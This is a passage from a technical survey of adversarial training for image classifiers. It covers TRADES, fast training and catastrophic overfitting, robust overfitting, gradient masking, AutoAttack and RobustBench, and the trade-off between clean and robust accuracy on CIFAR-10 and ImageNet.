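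The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image. If an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31, so the classifier is penalized even though its predicted label is the same. If the attack changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the predicted label changes and the divergence is 0.75.

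The attack in the inner maximization differs slightly from the one in PGD training. It searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean image's output, regardless of the correct label. The search starts from a copy of the original image with very faint random noise added, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original, which would give a gradient search no direction to follow. Developers can also apply the second term to unlabelled images, because it does not involve the label.

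The weight $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the training gives up for stable outputs. With $\beta$ at zero, only the ordinary loss remains. With a very large $\beta$, the best classifier is one that gives the same output for every image, which is perfectly stable and useless. Zhang and colleagues (who write the weight as $1/\lambda$) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and an epsilon of 0.031, or about 8/255:

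| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.1, the same range of $\beta$ raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

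With a larger network and a $\beta$ of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Most of this difference later turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs ten gradient calculations for the attack in addition to the usual one for the parameters. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimated from the public code that the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues would take 83 hours on their own graphics card. One-step attacks would remove most of the extra computation, but training on them had failed.

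Wong and colleagues found that training with a one-step attack could work if the attack started from a random point in the perturbation set instead of the original image. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
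| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

All five runs used a smaller network than that of Mądry and colleagues, lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate (the size of the parameter steps) that rises and then falls. These changes account for much of the reduction in training time from 83 hours. Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training could be as effective as PGD training. In their own results, one-step training was 4.6 points behind when both ran to the end, but it reached a target of 45% in 6 minutes, while PGD took 17.

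The two runs that ended at 0.0% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD quickly falls to nearly zero, even on the training images, while the network remains robust to the one-step attack used in training. The cause may be related to where the attacked pixels end up. Suppose a pixel starts at a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ from its original value, and the attack tries to raise it. A step of $\epsilon$ takes it to the upper limit half of the time and otherwise leaves it between the original value and the limit. A step of $1.25\epsilon$, or 10/255, takes it to the limit in 62.5% of cases, and a step of $2\epsilon$, or 16/255, always does. A step of $\epsilon$ from the original image also always reaches the limit. In both failed runs, therefore, nearly every pixel moved by the full $\epsilon$, and the training images contained hardly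 any smaller changes. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole perturbation set.

Training can still collapse with random starts. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained for longer with a different learning-rate schedule, and the recommended step size of 10/255 also led to a collapse, so they had to reduce it to 7/255. Wong and colleagues guarded against collapse by testing the network with PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping as soon as accuracy dropped. This recovered 39% to 40% robust accuracy from the two failed runs, but with only about 71% clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) surveys later remedies, which include stronger random noise, penalties on abnormal adversarial examples and step sizes that adapt to each image.

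Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a collapse by saving a network's parameters every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine of the angle between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The one-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images. This was gradient masking that arose from the training loop rather than by design. Even a three-step PGD test misleadingly showed accuracy rising to 86% during the collapse.

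Pan also suggests why training does not recover. He kept a running average of the parameters, weighted toward recent values, and its robust accuracy stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. He then measured the training loss and robust accuracy at points on the straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the training loss hardly changes in this direction, gradient descent does little to move the parameters back toward the average.

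Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch and, if it has dropped by more than a set amount, to replace the parameters with their running average. This works only if the average is still robust, and with plain FGSM training the average eventually loses its robustness too. Pan therefore combined the remedy with a loss that penalises differences between the scores on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the method slightly outperformed multi-step training with roughly half the computation.

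*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to particular images. Zhao and colleagues divided each training batch into four groups by how confident the network was in the right label, then doubled epsilon to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger changes to the group with the highest confidence, but was prone to collapse when they were applied to the group with the lowest, most of which the network already misclassified. Pan's measurements partly fit this, since the images on which the right label had the smallest lead lost their robustness first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network that cannot classify an image by its content learns to use the attack pattern instead, much as a network with a backdoor responds to a planted trigger. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic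 Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops the same comparison, which also fits the label leaking that Mądry and colleagues saw.

Zhao and colleagues therefore varied epsilon from 4/255 for the images their network classified least confidently to 12/255 for those it classified most confidently, and adjusted the training labels of misclassified images. Their network reached 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, with about a tenth of the computation that multi-step methods need. This figure is not comparable with Pan's 50.5%, which was measured under AutoAttack, a harder test. For other methods in the same comparison, accuracy was about five to seven points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD.

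### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also go wrong when the attack is strong and keeps working. In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or at least not get worse. Rice and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for robust accuracy. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues over 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD and cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean accuracy improved slightly over the same period, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

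The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Epsilon | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training a published network and varied considerably between epochs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Under L2 limits, the drops were smaller on the three datasets of small images, between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

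Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists only a weak attack and fails against a stronger one even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the training attack on the training images but does so less and less well on new ones, so the problem appears only on held-out images. Robust overfitting can occur in one-step training even when catastrophic overfitting does not.

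The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the parameters from the best epoch. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, only 0.2 points below the best of any epoch. Several other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Masking out a random square of each image gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images and their labels gave 50.9%, and penalising large parameters gave at most 47.0%. Larger networks were more robust, but still lost accuracy after their peak. Only additional data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best epoch reached 59.8%, but accuracy varied so much between epochs that early stopping was still necessary.

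TRADES's apparent lead of nearly ten points over plain PGD training was mostly an effect of stopping early. Its public code stopped one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, close to the peak in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under a somewhat stronger version of PGD, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%, and PGD training also had the higher clean accuracy, at 86.1% against 84.1%. Both methods benefited from having their best epoch chosen on the test images. TRADES still lets a developer set the balance between clean and robust accuracy through $\beta$.

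### Should the attacker and the defender share a loss?

In the min-max objective, the attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy loss and the defender tries to lower it, which makes the objective a zero-sum game. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this loss is the wrong goal for the attacker. Whether the label is wrong is what matters to both sides, but this is a yes-or-no quantity without a useful gradient, so training substitutes a smooth loss that is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error. The substitution is sound for the defender, because lowering an upper bound limits the error, but the attacker can raise the bound without causing any error.

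Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier, shown here with ten labels. Suppose that for one attacked image, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The right label still has the highest probability, so the attack has failed, yet the cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.11 \approx 2.2$. For another attacked image, the classifier gives the right label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51. Its answer is wrong, but the loss is only $-\log 0.49 \approx 0.7$. An attacker who maximises this loss picks the first image, although only the second is an adversarial example.

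Their alternative gives the attacker a different goal. If $Z_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{j \neq y} \left[ Z_j(x+\delta) - Z_y(x+\delta) \right],$$

the perturbation that gives some wrong label the largest lead over the right one. The lead is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy loss at $x + \delta^*$, as before. Since the two sides now pursue different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum. The corresponding attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the most successful result. On CIFAR-10 that means nine searches per image, and on ImageNet it would mean 999.

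Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255 and compared the best epoch, chosen on held-out images, with the last one:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
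| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |

Robust accuracy here means accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. BETA almost eliminated robust overfitting, so its last epoch was about as good as its best. But stopping PGD training early gives nearly the same robustness as BETA with the same number of steps, with slightly lower clean accuracy. BETA with 20 steps did better, but it used twice as many steps as the other methods.

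Robey and colleagues take the disappearance of robust overfitting as a sign that the wrong loss caused it. The experiment cannot establish this, because BETA changes the attacker's goal and also searches more, computing nine gradients for each one in PGD. A fairer test would give PGD the same amount of computation. The choice of loss may also matter less in practice than in the ten-label example. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is also a gap between scores. The network's accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with this loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with the cross-entropy loss.

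BETA performed well as a test of trained networks. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of those under AutoAttack, which runs for longer and uses restarts. However, one of AutoAttack's components, which also aims at particular wrong labels, did as well as BETA or slightly better with the same number of steps.

The theoretical gain also depends on finding the true maximum of the lead, which training cannot guarantee. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest lead is not positive, no adversarial example exists in the perturbation set. But a gradient search on a neural network may stop at a local maximum, whichever loss it uses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates these results, leaves a convergence analysis of BETA for future work.

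## Testing whether a defence works, and how robust image classifiers are now

The robust accuracy reported for a training method is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. When researchers ran stronger attacks, several published defences turned out to have almost no robustness. Adversarially trained classifiers were much more robust to these attacks. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to almost 74%.

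### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. It can arise by accident during training, as in catastrophic overfitting, or result from a defence's design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished three types of defence whose design masks gradients and developed an attack for each.

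A defence has shattered gradients if one of its steps has no useful slope. Suppose it rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the slope is zero. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. That function can return its input unchanged, because rounding barely changes a pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts numerical instability and incorrect gradients as shattering.

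Stochastic gradients arise when a defence uses randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws, which favours changes that work on most of them.

Exploding and vanishing gradients often occur when a defence evaluates a network repeatedly and feeds each output into the next round. The overall gradient is the product of the slopes from each round, so fifty rounds with a slope of 0.5 give a gradient of about $10^{-15}$, and fifty with a slope of 2 give about $10^{15}$. The attacker can avoid calculating a gradient through the repeated step by searching only among images that the step leaves unchanged.

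Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, presented at the same conference, has since withstood many thorough evaluations.

The 2018 work also lists five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
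- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger epsilon does not raise the attack's success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has failed to make use of its access to the model. However, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that a defence with high accuracy under white-box attack but only fair accuracy under black-box attack probably combines some real robustness with some masking.

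The absence of these signs proves much less. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some defences with obfuscated gradients do not show the five signs, and object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. They were concerned mainly with defences that inject random noise into the network.

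Such defences continue to appear. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, which is supposed to also remove the attacker's changes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the method's apparent robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues re-tested it in 2025 with correct gradients and enough random draws.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

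An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. The attacker looks for the component that makes standard attacks fail and designs the attack to overcome it, often using BPDA or averaging. This takes skill, and developers often do it badly when they test their own defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Tramèr and colleagues in which new adaptive attacks broke many defences that had been published with adaptive tests.

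Adaptive attacks are also slow to develop, and they differ from one defence to the next, so their results are hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. **PGD with cross-entropy loss and automatic step sizes.** The attack adjusts its own steps as it goes, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing a bad step size.
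2. **The same attack with a different loss.** This loss depends on the gaps between the network's scores and not on their overall scale.
3. **A targeted smallest-change attack, called FAB.** It has a different goal from the first two attacks, so it may succeed where they get stuck.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack uses no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio:

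$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_y$ is the score of the right label and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the right label, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. With scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still $-0.5$. Inflating the scores, which was how defensive distillation defeated earlier attacks, therefore does not help against this loss.

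Each attack runs only on the pictures that the network still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. A small example in the RobustBench documentation uses 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and an adversarially trained network that labels 46 of them correctly. The first attack misleads the network on 19 of the 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27. Accuracy falls from 92% to 54% after the first attack and to 52% after the second. An ordinary PGD attack lowers it only to 58%.

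Talluri reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack takes more computation on more robust models, because pictures that withstand the attacks go through all four of them. Scionis and colleagues counted 192 passes through the network per picture for a model with no L-infinity robustness, and 6,691 for one of the most robust.

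Under the L-infinity limits that most published results use, AutoAttack is hard to improve on with other gradient attacks, though it is not the strongest possible test. Scionis and colleagues compared it with their own combination of attacks, at up to 12,000 passes per picture, on 13 models they had not used to design the combination. Under L-infinity limits, the models' accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower against AutoAttack than against the combination, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger. Under L2 limits, it was weaker by 1.5 points on average. But the combination contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it would not reveal a defence that misleads all of them.

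### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The classifier always gives the same output for the same input.
- The classifier does not solve an optimisation problem each time it labels a picture.

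Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. The rules may bias the ranking, because they would exclude a randomised defence even if it worked. Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network, so that the organisers can run the test themselves.

The organisers also invite adaptive attacks on the listed models, and record the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. An automatic warning appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. The organisers added the warning after testing a network in which only the largest internal values in each layer pass to the next. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points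 of the drop. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced accuracy to 7.4%.

Four of the defences at the bottom of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, have almost no robustness. They score 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Two of the four appeared at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

Misleading results also occur near the top. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could use, but it also makes the slope zero for those values. For three of the networks with MeanSparse added, the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack without and with it, and then under an attack that uses BPDA to get past the flat region.

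| Original network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | BPDA attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 record | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears under the attack adapted to the defence, and the network does slightly worse than the original. The MeanSparse networks are still highly robust because they are built on adversarially trained networks. But AutoAttack alone would have ranked the first of them top. MeanSparse also satisfies all three entry rules, so defences that satisfy the rules still need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

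Adversarial examples built on the network underlying a defence can also transfer to the defended network. One defence added a component modelled on stable physical systems to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The defended network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the test also included adversarial examples built on the original network.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

These entries, selected from the same table, show how adversarial training has progressed. In the network names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width of those layers, as a multiple of a basic size.

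| Training | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled photographs, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated images, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
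| Better generated images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Scaling laws, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for a large part of the gain. The best entry that uses the same type of network as the 2018 entry and no extra images scores 58.04%, which is 14 points higher. Most of the remaining gain came from more images and larger networks. Comparing pairs of entries from the same paper gives a rough idea of how much each contributed.

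The clearest evidence that extra data improves robustness comes from a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. They trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without additional photographs. The additional photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. This would be expected if robust overfitting is part of the problem.

A generative model can produce as many synthetic images as the developer's budget allows, but their quality seems to matter more than their number. With a WideResNet-28-10, 100 million images from 2021 gave 63.38% robust accuracy, and 20 million from better generators in 2023 gave 67.31%. The two projects also differed in other ways, so the images don't account for all of the improvement.

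Larger networks help most when there is plenty of data. With 100 million synthetic images, moving from a small ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 raised robust accuracy from 58.50% to 63.38%, and moving to a WideResNet-70-16 raised it to 66.10%. Without extra images, one training method gained only 1.35 points from replacing a WideResNet-34-10 with a WideResNet-70-16.

The ranking has hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) found that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy under any recorded attack is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy.

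For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an epsilon of 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, reached 56.3% robust accuracy with a large network, 2.8 points above earlier work. The highest AutoAttack accuracy in Bunzel's data is 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse, however, and the fitted attack lowered the scores of such networks by two to three points on the smaller datasets.

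### How far more computation could go

The 2024 record came from a study of why such a simple dataset remained unsolved. To test whether the cause was too little computation, Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to many training runs and predict the results of larger ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, whose quality they measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero if the two match. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst version to 1.65 for the best. With few exceptions, they trained each network on an image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

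Their main formula predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the minimum loss, which neither a larger network nor a larger dataset can reduce. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs with their best generator, and fitted the effect of image quality to runs with three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two further generators.

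With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. According to the fitted exponents, ten times the computation is best spent on a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the network behind the 2023 record was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Smaller networks also take less computation to run, and halving the size from the optimum adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training.

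The record network used TRADES, 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its training data had one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. This is up to a billion times the computation behind the record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors of the time. The exact figure could be badly wrong because the extrapolation is so long, but it leaves little doubt that the methods of 2024 cannot close the gap through scale alone. Better training algorithms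 or network designs could change the estimate.

To understand the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people were 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. By this estimate, people can no longer match about 10% of the attacked pictures to their labels.

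Using a stricter count, Bartoldson and colleagues found fewer invalid pictures: 727, or 7.3% of the test set. This count treated a picture as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

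These pictures suggest that an epsilon of 8/255, which is meant to preserve a picture's content, sometimes lets an attack change it. When that happens, the benchmark still counts the original label as correct, though a person would call it a mistake. Without the invalid pictures, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. The gap is still 17 points, so invalid pictures explain only a small part of the network's errors.

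Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human estimate closely matches the plateau in their scaling laws. The match is suggestive, but the plateau is an extrapolation and the human estimate comes from three members of the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the study does not measure how people would do on pictures made to mislead them. It is still untested whether invalid pictures are as common in other datasets.

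### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so they don't show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The simplest comparison is with the best ordinary classifier for each dataset, but part of the difference in accuracy then comes from the networks' different designs. A fairer comparison uses an ordinary classifier of the same design. Published figures for the exact design existed for only 90 models, and Bunzel used a closely related design for another 94.

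The gaps below are averages in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Gap to the best ordinary classifier | Gap to the same or a related design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

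An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of a typical design has 96% clean accuracy, so a drop of eight points, to 88%, triples its error rate from 4% to 12%. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, although the exact figure is based on only ten models.

These averages include many older and weaker models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity limit average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The record network's 93.68% is 1.1 points below the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 in the RobustBench table. This gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training because the record network is much larger and had 300 million extra images, which might also have improved an ordinary classifier. The published figures for ordinary networks also come from different training recipes, so the gaps between matched networks are approximate.

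Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. One such combination reached 95.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping 68.06% robust accuracy.

### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist changes from one perturbation set, but a real attacker may make changes outside that set. Scionis and colleagues tested the same networks under several norms, including L1, which sums the sizes of all the changes. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for six of these networks. Both ResNet-18 networks come from the same paper.

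| Trained against | L1, limit 12 | L2, limit 0.5 | L-infinity, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2023, with synthetic images) | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| L0 (a limit on how many pixels change) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

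Training against L-infinity changes also gives good protection under the L2 limit, but very little under the L1 limit. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. An L1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change twelve of them from 0 to 1, whereas L-infinity training never moves any value by more than about 0.03. This change has an L2 size of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, seven times the L2 limit in the table, so the L1 test is also harsher than the L2 test. But networks trained against L1 or L2 changes still keep 40% to 52% accuracy under the L1 limit, so the harsher test only partly explains the L-infinity networks' failure.

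The network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity together was less accurate under each norm than the ResNet-18 trained against L2 alone. It is an older network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training against several norms.

Network design affects how far robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models, all trained against L-infinity changes. One of them kept 45.3% accuracy under L-infinity attack but 4.8% under L2 attack with a limit of 3. A network by Singh and colleagues kept 51.3% and 31.3% under the same attacks. Singh and colleagues had replaced the network's first stage, which cuts the picture into patches, with a series of convolutions. They reported that such changes improved robustness to unseen L1 and L2 attacks even more than to the L-infinity attacks used in training.

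Rankings can also change when the attacker keeps to the same norm but uses a different limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the L-infinity limit, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The top-ranked model may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who expects an attacker to use a different limit from the benchmark's.

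Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of image damage not designed as attacks, but it can lower accuracy on some kinds, such as fog. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, an ordinarily trained classifier labelled 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after heavy artificial fog was added. Three networks trained against L-infinity changes labelled only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

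An attacker who can choose among several types of change is even harder to resist. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that covers 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths. Average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing when Dai's team counted only the most damaging attack.

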